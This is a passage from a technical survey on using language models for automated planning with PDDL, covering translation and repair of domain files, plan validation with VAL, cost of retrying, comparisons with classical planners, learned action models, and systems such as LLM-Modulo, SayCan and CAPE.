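If a file parses, a planner can test whether the task has a solution, but a file with a missing precondition usually passes this test.

*ALPSBench* (Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues), another study from the workshop, tested models on 24 domains that people had written from scratch, so that the models couldn't have memorized them. The models received the types and predicates and had to write the actions. For 16 of the domains, the study generated plans from both the model's file and the correct one, and counted the files as equivalent only if every plan from each was valid in the other. When GPT-5-mini wrote the actions one at a time and could revise earlier ones, all of its files parsed after up to three syntax corrections, but only four of the 16 passed the equivalence test. No combination of model and method passed on more than five.

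For the eight hardest domains, the researchers compared one plan from each file on four problems per domain. In the most common discrepancy, a file accepted the correct plan but also produced a plan that the correct rules forbid, as the faulty ferry model does.

### Why the files cannot prove themselves right

Suppose one user asks for c1 to cross and another asks for both cars to cross. For both requests, a translator writes the same domain file and the same problem file, whose only goal is (at c1 l2). The files are faithful to the first request but not to the second. A program that checks only the files must return the same result both times, so it either rejects a faithful translation or accepts an unfaithful one.

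The argument applies to every check that uses only the PDDL, including proving that the plan is optimal and running VAL on the same files. These checks can still find suspicious patterns. In the faulty ferry model, board deletes (empty-ferry) but no precondition uses that fact, so a program could warn that something may be missing, though whether it is depends on how the ferry being modeled works.

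Showing that a translation is faithful therefore requires evidence from outside the files. The original description is one source, though it may be incomplete. The table shows three others.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Whether the plan's actions work in the states it reaches | Rules the plan doesn't test, and wishes missing from the goal |
| A trusted formal model | Whether both models allow the same plans or describe the same task | Whether the trusted model is itself right |
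| A person | Whether the goal and rules match what the user meant | Details that the person overlooks |

### PDDLCoder

PDDLCoder, by Laule and colleagues, combines most of these checks in a repair loop. It writes both PDDL files from a description that names the actions but leaves out their preconditions and effects, as well as all the predicates. It also receives a minimal list of each action's parameters. A language model decides which tool to use next, for up to 50 rounds:

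- File tools create, read and edit the PDDL. If an edit causes a syntax error, the tool rejects it and returns the error.
- Syntax tools run VAL and the stricter first stage of Fast Downward.
- A planning tool runs Fast Downward for up to a minute. If there is no plan, it reports details such as how many facts and actions are reachable.
- A feedback tool has a second language model compare the plan with the original description. This model doesn't see the PDDL, so it has to judge whether the steps make sense.

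To test the results, the researchers built NL-pddlgym, a collection of 711 problems in 23 domains, each with a simulator that runs the finished plan under the true rules. PDDLCoder cannot use the simulator while it works. The test set has 106 problems in four domains, with plans of 2 to 557 steps. Three of the domains are standard, and the researchers invented the fourth, in which a robot sorts rings onto pegs.

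Each attempt receives one of four levels. At level 0 the PDDL is invalid, at level 1 the planner finds no plan, at level 2 the plan fails in the simulator, and at level 3 the plan solves the task. The table compares PDDLCoder with two earlier translation systems, NL2Plan and VML_PDDL, which the researchers adapted for the test. It also includes two methods in which the model plans directly. One uses written reasoning, and the other, ISR-LLM, checks and revises its own plans. All five methods used DeepSeek V4 Flash.

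| Method | Invalid PDDL | No plan | Plan fails | Solved | Input tokens per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 | 172,979 | 32,809 |
| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 | 149,728 | 44,023 |
| VML_PDDL | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 | 83,339 | 123,072 |
| Direct, with reasoning | – | – | 27 | 79 | 2,474 | 7,410 |
| Direct, ISR-LLM | – | – | 32 | 74 | 13,467 | 22,759 |

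Invalid files caused most of the older systems' failures. VML_PDDL had no external syntax checker. NL2Plan had one, but couldn't change an invalid action name after choosing it, and received feedback on its plan only once.

Both direct methods beat the two older translation systems. PDDLCoder solved 16 more tasks than direct planning with reasoning but used about 21 times as many tokens, or roughly 1.3 million extra tokens per additional task solved. Most of them were input tokens, which cost less than output tokens, especially with caching.

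Fourteen of the 16 additional tasks were in the satellite domain. In the ring domain, direct planning solved one more task than PDDLCoder. Direct planning with reasoning solved no task with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the task with the most objects.

The researchers also removed parts of PDDLCoder to measure what each contributed. One version left out the translator that normally converts a plan into the simulator's simpler action format before the second model sees it.

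| Version | Invalid PDDL | No plan | Plan fails | Solved | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 | 32,809 |
| Feedback on the untranslated plan | 7 | 1 | 11 | 87 | 41,477 |
| No feedback on the plan | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 | 15,128 |
| File tools only | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 | 18,176 |
| Same tools in a fixed order | 19 | 2 | 25 | 60 | 57,248 |

Feedback on the plan raised the number of solved tasks by 22 and more than doubled the output tokens. It helped most with the rings, where success rose from 40 to 93 percent. In Hanoi, where the task is to move a tower of disks, success was higher without feedback, at 85 percent against 75 percent. That is a difference of two tasks, and the researchers ran each version only once.

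The fixed order did worse than even the file tools alone. In that version, the model had to rewrite a whole file for every correction. The two designs also had different limits on the number of rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of letting the model choose its tools.

Changing the language model made a bigger difference than removing any tool. PDDLCoder solved 65 tasks with Gemma 4 31B, 56 with gpt-oss-120b, 11 with Qwen 3.6 35B, 1 with GLM 4.7 Flash and none with Llama 4 Scout. Gemma usually wrote valid files but often failed to detect that a plan was impossible, so 31 of its plans failed. The two weakest models mostly couldn't fix their syntax errors and often submitted the same invalid edit until the rounds ran out.

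### A repair that adds a false rule

In one of PDDLCoder's successful runs, a repair fixed the plan without making the rules accurate. The robot had to sort four rings onto pegs of matching color, with five pegs available. The first version of the PDDL let the robot take any ring from a peg, even one underneath another. The planner put the yellow ring on top of the green one and then took the green ring from underneath.

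After the second model pointed out the mistake, DeepSeek V4 Flash added a rule that each peg can hold only one ring, and the new plan worked in the simulator. The description contains no such rule, and Laule and colleagues acknowledge that other repairs were possible.

The rule did no harm here because one peg was free. With five rings on five pegs, the rule would let the robot lift a ring but only put it back where it came from. The planner would report that two rings can't trade places, although the real robot could swap them by temporarily stacking one ring on another. A developer who reused the domain file after this success would find the false rule only on a later task.

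### Language models as critics

Comparing the PDDL files directly with the description could reveal such a rule. Automating this requires a program that can interpret the description, usually another language model.

Rosa and colleagues ran such a critic after the parser, planner and VAL, and returned its objections to the translating model. They then checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand and found 13 correct, little better than chance. The critic had accepted nine faithful files and three unfaithful ones, and rejected four unfaithful files and eight faithful ones.

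With a critic this unreliable, a repair loop can increase the number of accepted files without increasing the number of correct ones. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1-mini was both translator and critic. On 60 tasks from three domains without an equivalence test, repair raised the share of accepted files from 40 to 42 percent, but the share that matched the reference file, apart from object names, fell from 67 to 57 percent. A file can differ from the reference and still be faithful, but a drop this large suggests that repair spoiled some good files. Repair worked better with Claude Opus 4.7 on Planetarium, where the share of files equivalent to the correct ones rose from 97 to 100 percent.

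Critics also struggle with domain files. In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun and colleagues added or removed a predicate in some action definitions and asked nine models 360 questions about whether the definitions were right. On the yes/no questions, the models called 29 percent of the correct definitions faulty and missed 12 percent of the faulty ones. When asked to name the error, they succeeded 45 percent of the time if a predicate was missing and 55 percent if there was an extra one. The best model, o4-mini, found and correctly described the error in 75 percent of cases where the question gave no hint about its type. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

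False alarms matter because a repair loop acts on them. In the comparison of writing methods, Tantakoun and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro review actions written by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. It suggested changes to 81 percent of the actions and often proposed removing necessary predicates. The share of files that parsed rose from 95 to 97 percent, but the precondition score fell from 66 to 55 percent.

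To be worthwhile, repair also has to work better than the simpler option of starting again. Kagitha and colleagues found that three rounds of revision with feedback from a planner and validator did about as well as four independent attempts, which use the same number of model calls. But they counted the independent attempts as successful if any of the four was correct, and a real user would need some way to recognize the correct one.

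### Plans as tests

A person who knows the ferry but not PDDL can still help find errors by giving examples of plans that should and shouldn't work. The seven-step plan should work, and "board c1, board c2" should fail at the second step. These two examples are enough to expose the missing precondition in board.

*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) studies repairs based on such examples, using 12 standard domains that earlier researchers had damaged by randomly adding and removing preconditions and effects. A conventional program searches for the smallest set of changes that makes every test come out right. Its repairs always pass all the tests, but on average only 69 percent of its changes were among the true corrections, and it found only 41 percent of those corrections. Several different repairs can pass the same tests, and the program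 does not use the names in the domain, which would help it choose between them.

Language models had the opposite strengths. GLM 5.2 saw only the damaged file and none of the tests, yet 93 percent of the changes it proposed were correct, and it found 83 percent of the true corrections. It could infer from a name like "empty-ferry" what an action probably requires, though it may also have reproduced these well-known domains from its training data. Its repaired files passed only 82 percent of the tests. The highest pass rate for a model that saw the tests was 92 percent, from DeepSeek V4 Pro.

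A system could combine the two methods by having a language model propose repairs and a program reject any that fail a test. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher compare the methods but do not evaluate the combination. Even a repair that passed every test could contain a rule that none of the examples use, so someone would have to choose examples that cover each precondition and effect.

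## Checking a finished plan instead of restricting each step

A developer who has both PDDL files can use them with a validator as well as with a classical planner. A language model writes a whole plan in formal syntax, and the validator uses the files to accept or reject it. If the plan is rejected, the model tries again. This takes one model call per attempt instead of one per action, but every attempt may fail.

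### What VAL checks

VAL, the standard validator for PDDL, grew out of an international planning competition whose entrants produced over 5,000 plans. The competition used PDDL2.1, a new version of the language with an exactly defined meaning. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, explain that this definition created a consensus on what a valid plan is, which made an automatic validator possible.

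VAL takes the domain file, the problem file and a plan. Like the simple plan checker described earlier, it tests the form of each action, then its preconditions, and finally the goal. If an action is inapplicable, VAL reports the step and the unmet preconditions. The table shows the results for five ferry plans.

| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| tow(c2, l1) | Rejected, because the domain file has no such action |
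| board(c1, l1), board(c2, l1), sail(l1, l2), debark(c1, l2), debark(c2, l2) | Rejected at the second action, because empty-ferry is false |
| board(c1, l1), sail(l1, l2), debark(c1, l2) | Rejected at the end, because at(c2, l2) is missing |
| The seven-step plan | Accepted |
| sail(l1, l2), sail(l2, l1), then the seven-step plan | Accepted, despite two useless crossings |

The check is fast even for long plans. A ferry action has at most three preconditions and three effects, so a 1,000-step plan requires at most 6,000 lookups and changes, plus the comparison with the goal.

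PDDL2.1 also has actions that take time, and these can require a condition to hold until they end. For example, a ferry crossing might require the ramp to stay up. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) defines a plan with such actions as executable only if these conditions hold throughout, and as valid only if its final state also satisfies the goal. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) also covers quantities that change continuously, such as fuel running down during a crossing.

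### Construction and rejection

When the model picks each action from a list of applicable ones, every sequence it produces is executable. With validation, the model can write anything, and VAL rejects any plan that is not valid according to the PDDL files.

| | List-restricted choice | Whole plans with a validator |
|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee covers | Every sequence is executable | Every accepted plan is valid |
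| How it can fail | The sequence never reaches the goal | No plan passes |
| When software applies the rules | Before each action | After the whole plan |
| Model calls | One per action | One per attempt |

If a program returns only sequences that reach the goal, choosing each action from a list of applicable ones guarantees valid plans, just as a validator does, though either method may return no plan. A robot can carry out actions from the list as the model chooses them, since each one is possible, but with a validator it has to wait for a complete plan that passes.

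A developer could salvage part of a rejected plan by keeping the actions before the first failure and having a planner or the model continue from there. The kept actions are executable, but they may not bring the plan closer to its goal. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, had a classical planner complete plans that language models had begun. Even when the model had made some progress, the planner's part was as long as a complete optimal plan in 52.3 percent of cases.

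### How many tries

Suppose each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others. Let E be the expected number of attempts until one passes. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − p the process starts over:

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, so E = 1/p

The probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance that one attempt passes | Expected attempts | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
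|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | Almost zero |
| 50% | 2 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10 | 35% |
| 1% | 100 | 90% |

Let W be the price of writing one whole plan, C the price of choosing one action, n the number of actions, and q the chance that a list-restricted run reaches the goal. If failed runs also take n calls, rejection is cheaper when

W/p < nC/q, or p > qW/(nC)

If all calls use the same amount of compute and every list-restricted run succeeds, this becomes p > 1/n. Rejection then uses less compute if more than one attempt in seven passes for the seven-step ferry plan, or more than one in 50 for a 50-step plan.

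Prices per call are rarely equal, though. In the earlier example, 50 separate choices cost as much as 222,500 input tokens without caching, and one whole plan cost as much as 2,000. Rejection therefore has the lower input cost if more than 0.9 percent of attempts pass. This threshold rises to 6.6 percent if cached tokens cost 0.1 times the normal price, and to 14.3 percent if they cost 0.025 times the normal price. A model that reasons at length before writing each plan needs a higher pass rate, because W also includes its output tokens. Rejection also has an advantage in speed, because its attempts can run at the same time, while each separate choice has to wait for the previous one.

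For long enough plans, choosing each action separately takes fewer model calls than generating whole plans until one passes the check. If a model gets each action right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a 20-step plan passes 12 percent of the time and takes about eight attempts, compared with 20 calls to choose the actions separately. A 50-step plan passes only 0.5 percent of the time and takes about 194 attempts. The two methods take about the same number of calls at 33 steps, or at 278 steps if the model gets each action right 98 percent of the time.

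Estimating the number of attempts from an average pass rate can give a figure that is far too low, because tasks differ in difficulty. If half the tasks have a pass rate of 90 percent and the other half 1 percent, the average is 45.5 percent, which would mean about 2.2 attempts per task. The true average is about 51, almost all of it from the hard half. Retrying also requires some randomness, because a model that always picks its most likely token will write the same rejected plan again if the prompt stays the same.

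If a task has no solution, p is zero and the attempts never end. Rejecting any number of plans doesn't prove that no valid plan exists, so the program needs a limit on attempts. Language models rarely stop by themselves. The tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten unsolvable tasks, such as a delivery to a city without a truck. The models recognized that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those were on a single task in which a robot could never pick anything up. They called a solvable task impossible just once in 1,440 attempts.

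### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a general version of this loop in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argue that language models can neither plan nor check plans reliably, but are good at suggesting candidates. In LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan and several critics examine it. Hard critics, such as VAL for PDDL tasks, check correctness. Soft critics judge qualities such as style or fit with the user's preferences, and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the objections into the next prompt, and may report only that the plan was wrong, one error, or all the errors.

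A plan reaches the user only if every hard critic accepts it, so the system is as sound as those critics. Whether it finds a plan depends on the language model, because a critic can't accept a plan that the model never proposes.

GPT-4 alone solved about 34 percent of Blocksworld tasks in one attempt. When the plan validator VAL checked its plans and gave feedback for up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82 percent. With the same feedback, it solved 70 percent of tasks in a delivery domain and about 10 percent in Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with misleading names. If every Blocksworld task had a 34 percent chance of being solved on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, 15 attempts would solve 99.8 percent. The actual 82 percent suggests that some tasks were much harder than others or that the model kept repeating its mistakes.

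Anyone who has the PDDL files for VAL could give them to a classical planner instead, and Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient when it can solve the task. They argue for LLM-Modulo because many real problems don't fit into a planner's language. It is easier to combine separate checks for a budget, a timetable and a safety rule than to build one planner that handles all three. In their travel-planning test, which used rules such as a spending limit as critics, GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded only about 4 percent of the time, though this was about six times the earlier best of 0.7 percent.

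### Feedback or more attempts

The gains from such a loop could come from the feedback or simply from having more attempts. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated the two with GPT-4. They used a number puzzle, the coloring of graphs, and both versions of Blocksworld, and compared three arrangements:

- GPT-4 criticized its own answers. Results got worse in almost every domain, because GPT-4 often rejected correct answers and went on to a wrong one.
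- A sound verifier, which was VAL for the planning tasks, checked the answers and returned feedback. Results improved substantially, but the amount of detail in the feedback often made no difference.
- A sound verifier checked the answers, but GPT-4 received the original prompt again each time, with no feedback and no record of earlier attempts. This kept most of the improvement, and in some cases all of it.

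Most of the benefit therefore came from drawing more samples and reliably recognizing a good one. The last arrangement also takes less compute per attempt, since the prompt never grows.

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may make better use of criticism. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that models planned better on the same kinds of Blocksworld tasks when they reviewed their own plans. But review by a language model doesn't reliably help. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added a critic that reviewed each action before an agent took it, the share of solvable tasks that ended with an impossible action fell only from 67 to 66 percent. The share that ran out of calls rose from 0.6 to 15 percent, because every rejected proposal used one up. The critic was the same model as the agent and was given the same history, so it could easily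 make the same mistakes. Even a much better critic of this kind would not provide VAL's guarantee.

### Frontier models against classical planners

Less work is lost to rejected plans as models improve, and Corrêa and colleagues show how fast that has happened. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight competition domains. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes.

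Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 planning competition, solved 234 tasks, the most of any classical planner tested. DecStar, another winner that year, solved 227, and LAMA solved 204. The table compares Scorpion Maidu with two language models.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
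| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (elevator) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead comes mainly from two domains with repetitive plans, Childsnack and Spanner. Scorpion Maidu was ahead in four of the eight domains, so a developer with access to both would benefit from running both.

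Among earlier models, GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved only 20, or none when the names were random. One of GPT-5's plans had 1,729 steps. If errors were independent, a model would have to get at least 99.93 percent of its actions right to write half of its 1,000-step plans without a mistake.

Even with random names, Gemini may still have drawn on memory. Its reasoning shows that it often recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of the rules alone. But in the other four domains, which it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer tasks with random names than with the ordinary ones, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

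The classical planners ran on one processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds, while the language models needed clusters of graphics processors. A language model also doesn't guarantee a shortest plan.

In Blocksworld, though, it may often find one. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro tasks with ever more and taller towers. It found optimal plans for tasks with over 100 goal blocks, while LAMA, limited to 60 seconds, ran into trouble at about 25. Beyond a certain size, Gemini entered what the researchers call a "zone of instability", in which it solved some very large tasks perfectly and failed on others. (They describe its successful plans as strictly optimal, but also report that it solved about 58 percent of the tasks in one series and only 21 percent optimally, which is hard to reconcile.)

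### Why other tests look worse

Two studies from 2025 were much more pessimistic, largely because they tested older or smaller models. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models the PDDL files of 93 tasks. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, each solved 63.4 percent, compared with 97.85 percent for Fast Downward. Almost every model solved all the elevator tasks, but none solved more than 29 percent of the cocktail-mixing tasks.

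Goebel and Zips also measured what share of the planned actions could be carried out before the first mistake. It was 73.4 percent for o1 and 13.9 percent for Llama 405B. This share is a poor guide to success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher share than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking (67.9 against 51.1 percent) but solved far fewer tasks (41.9 against 63.4 percent). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plans were less than half as long, so many of them probably stopped before reaching the goal.

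Armony and colleagues tested 14 models, half of them small or old, on Blocksworld and delivery tasks. On average, only the first 2.65 actions of a plan were executable, and 21.9 percent of plans were valid. Results varied widely by model. In Blocksworld, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters solved 1 percent of the tasks, while OpenAI's o4-mini solved 94 percent. In about a third of the combinations of model, prompt and domain, fewer than half of the executable plans reached the goal.

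Newer models' success rates still vary widely by domain. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), Claude 4.6's success rate when planning directly ranged from 56.1 to 97.9 percent across three domains, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.2's ranged from 6.2 to 64.2 percent.

Names matter to some models far more than they did to Gemini 3.1 Pro. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* renamed the predicates of Blocksworld step by step without changing the rules. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 percent with the original names to 40 percent with every predicate renamed. The tested model wrote more malformed and inapplicable actions but never declined to answer.

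### Two planning abilities

Better models may not improve at every part of planning. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues analyzed how 11 open models answered the 1,040 questions in *ACPBench Hard*, and found that two separate abilities, which they call operational reasoning and structural enumeration, explained the results better than a single ability did.

Operational reasoning covers deciding whether an action is applicable, working out the next state, and checking a plan, all of which VAL does. Structural enumeration covers questions about the whole task, such as whether any sequence of actions can make a fact true, or which facts every plan must make true at some point. For example, every plan in the ferry task must make on(c1) true at some point, and no plan can put the ferry in two places at once.

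In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is a product:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns each difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the probability is 0.9 for operational reasoning and 0.3 for the other ability, the model answers correctly 27 percent of the time, and perfect operational reasoning would raise this only to 30 percent.

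Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but had little effect on structural enumeration. If this holds more widely, models will write fewer and fewer impossible actions but may still reach dead ends. A list of applicable actions would then prevent fewer mistakes, but search would still be useful.

These findings call for caution, partly because all the models were probably much smaller than the strongest commercial ones. The questions also tested separate skills, and a model might plan well without being able to list every fact that must be true at some point in any valid plan. A version with four abilities predicted new answers slightly better, though Huang and colleagues judged the gain too small to justify the added complexity. Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly in Sokoban, which has many dead ends, but it also fell behind the classical planner in the elevator domain,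 which has none.

### A low error rate is not a guarantee

If a model writes 300 plans and VAL accepts them all, the model could still have a failure rate of 1 percent, since a model with that rate would write 300 valid plans in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1 percent with the same confidence would take about 3,000 plans without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to tasks like the ones tested, because new names, a new domain or a few more blocks can change the failure rate considerably. VAL's guarantee applies to each plan it accepts, including plans for tasks unlike any the model has seen.

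Better models need fewer calls to provide this guarantee. If 99 percent of plans pass, the expected number of attempts is about 1.01, so rejected plans add almost no calls. Choosing each action from a list still takes one call per action, however good the model is. For a model this reliable, a validator gives the same assurance as the list with far fewer calls, provided nobody needs to act before the plan is complete.

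Checking a plan still requires a PDDL domain file, which costs money to write. If a model's plans fail 1 percent of the time and each failure wastes $20, then 10,000 unchecked plans lose about $2,000, which may be less than an expert would charge for the file. If each failure instead does $50,000 of damage to a robot, the same plans lose about $5 million, far more than the file would cost.

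## When the rules or the state are not fully known

List-restricted choice, classical planners and validators all need accurate information about which actions are possible. In the ferry task, a correct domain file and a fully known state provide it. Real projects often have less complete or less reliable information, and the guarantee that a plan can be executed then holds only as far as that information is correct.

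| Source | What remains of the guarantee | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A model written by a person | Listed actions are possible if the author described the task correctly | A condition nobody thought of |
| A simulator or program interface | Listed actions are possible in that program | The program differs from the real system |
| Rules learned cautiously from successful runs | Listed actions are possible if the records are accurate and the real rules have the assumed form | Useful actions are missing |
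| A learned estimate of feasibility | Each action has some chance of succeeding | A high estimate for an impossible action |
| A model written by a language model | Listed actions are possible in the language model's version of the task | Impossible actions on the list, or possible ones missing |

### Interfaces and learned rules

An interface is most reliable when it belongs to the program in which the model acts. In computer chess, the program determines which moves are legal. The chess environment in *LLM CHESS* (2025) lists them when the model calls `get_legal_moves`. The model can also submit a move without requesting the list, and gets an error message if the move is illegal. A warehouse simulation's list of applicable actions is reliable for the simulation but not necessarily for the real warehouse.

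Without a model or an interface, a program can learn the rules from records of successful runs. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) considers agents for which even one failed action is unacceptable, such as tiny robots delivering drugs inside a human body. Its program runs no experiments and treats as a precondition every fact that was true each time an action succeeded. The cautious model of Aineto and Scala begins the same way.

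Stern and Juba prove that any action the learned rules allow is also possible under the real rules and leads to the same state. This holds even if an action has an effect that can't be seen in the records. Suppose sailing raises the ferry's ramp, but the ramp was already up in every record. The program then makes a raised ramp a precondition for sailing, so it allows sailing only when the hidden effect would change nothing. But such a model often discards valid plans, as Aineto and Scala point out.

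More records remove unnecessary preconditions. Let |A| be the number of ground actions, |X| the number of variables that describe a state, and d the largest number of values a variable can have. Stern and Juba prove that m recorded runs are enough if

m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

With probability 1 − δ, the planner then fails to find a plan for at most a fraction ε of new tasks of the same kind. The ferry problem with two cars has ten ground actions and four variables: the position of each car, the ferry's location, and whether the ferry is empty. A car has three possible positions, so d = 3. With ε and δ both at 5 percent, the formula gives about 5,560 required runs.

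This is a worst-case figure for a program that learns each ground action separately. If it learns action schemas instead, a record of c1 boarding also provides information about c2. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, 2021) reports that, with this approach, at most two recorded runs were enough to learn the real rules in each of twelve competition domains.

### Rules written by a language model

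A correct successor generator can still produce a wrong list if the PDDL is wrong. The table compares the correct lists with those from the faulty ferry file described earlier, in which a car can board while the ferry is full.

| State | Correct list | List from the faulty file |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | board(c1, l1), board(c2, l1), sail(l1, l2) | The same |
| After c1 boards | debark(c1, l1), sail(l1, l2) | board(c2, l1), debark(c1, l1), sail(l1, l2) |
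| After the ferry sails to l2 | debark(c1, l2), sail(l2, l1) | The same |

Forcing the model to choose from the list doesn't help in the second state, because the list includes the impossible action. The other two lists are correct, so a short trial might not reveal the error. A faulty file can also keep a necessary action off the list, for example when (different l2 l1) is missing.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, measured how often rules written by a language model are wrong. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five matches. The model wrote a Python program that simulates the game and lists the legal moves, then revised it until the program agreed with all the records or the budget ran out. This worked well for five games without hidden information, including a new variant of chess. The table shows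 the results for five games with hidden information. For these games, the records given to the model included the hidden facts.

| Game | Tests passed on the five recorded matches | Tests passed on new matches |
|---|---|---|
| Quadranto (invented for the study) | 100% | 100% |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% |
| Hand of war (invented for the study) | 100% | 98.1% |
| Gin rummy | 78.2% | 74.6% |

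(Elsewhere in the paper, the figures for gin rummy are 84 and 79 percent.) For three of the games, the program matched every record it was written from but still made mistakes in new matches. The tests also covered predicted states and rewards, so not all of these mistakes were about legal moves. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), which trains smaller models to write such programs, likewise assumes the code is correct when a search uses its list of legal actions.

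A language model can also write code that only checks whether moves are legal, without simulating the whole game. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AutoHarness* with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Illegal moves had caused 78 percent of the model's losses in a chess competition. The model wrote code for each of 145 text games and revised it whenever the game rejected a move. In new test runs, every move was legal.

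With this code checking its moves, the model won 56 percent of its games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38 percent, across 16 two-player games. If the code rejected a move, the model received a warning and tried again.

The test covered about 10,000 moves per game. If errors are independent, a perfect score rules out error rates above about 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only for positions like those tested. The score also counts only illegal moves, so a chess program that never allowed castling could still get 100 percent. The method needs a working game to reject illegal moves while the model is writing the code, so it still relies on a simulator to determine which moves are legal.

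### SayCan: feasibility as a probability

A robot in a kitchen has no program that can tell it exactly which actions will work. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, therefore used estimates. Their system, SayCan, chooses among skills such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". For each skill a, it calculates

score(a) = P(a | x) · F(a, s)

P(a | x) is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next step, given the instruction and the steps so far. F(a, s) is the estimated chance that the robot can complete the skill in the current state s. Multiplying the two assumes that a completed skill is useful with probability P(a | x) and a failed one never is. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, adds its description to the prompt and repeats until "done" scores highest.

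The source of the estimate depends on the skill. For picking up objects, it comes from a neural network trained on successful and failed attempts. The researchers rescaled its output by hand, treating 0.2 or less as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain. For putting an object down, they set the estimate to 1 in every state and relied on the language model to have the robot pick something up first.

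To illustrate the product with an invented example, suppose a ferry has car c1 on board, so car c2 can't board, but the language model still ranks loading c2 first.

| Action | Language model's probability | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| board(c2, l1) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| sail(l1, l2) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The ferry sails, which is the correct action. But if the estimate for boarding were 0.5 instead of 0.1, its product would be 0.30, and the system would try to load the second car. A correct list of applicable actions would exclude boarding, however highly the model scored it.

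Even a feasible skill may fail when the robot tries it, so each added step lowers the chance that the whole plan works.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct plan for 84 percent of them and carried out 74 percent successfully. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 percent. Without the feasibility estimates, only 67 percent of the plans in the mock kitchen were correct. The estimates helped most with the 11 instructions that tested whether the system accounted for the current situation, raising the share of correct plans from 18 to 64 percent.

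The researchers attributed 35 percent of the errors to the feasibility estimates and 65 percent to the language model, so perfect estimates would not have prevented most of the errors. On long tasks, the model often stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects.

### CAPE: correcting a step after a precondition error

Instead of ranking feasible actions, a system can let the model propose a step and explain what is wrong if the step is impossible. Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *CAPE*, do this in four steps:

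1. A language model writes the next step in English.
2. A second model matches it to the most similar permitted action.
3. A program compares the action's preconditions with the current state.
4. If a precondition is unmet, the program adds the error to the prompt, and the language model proposes a corrective step.

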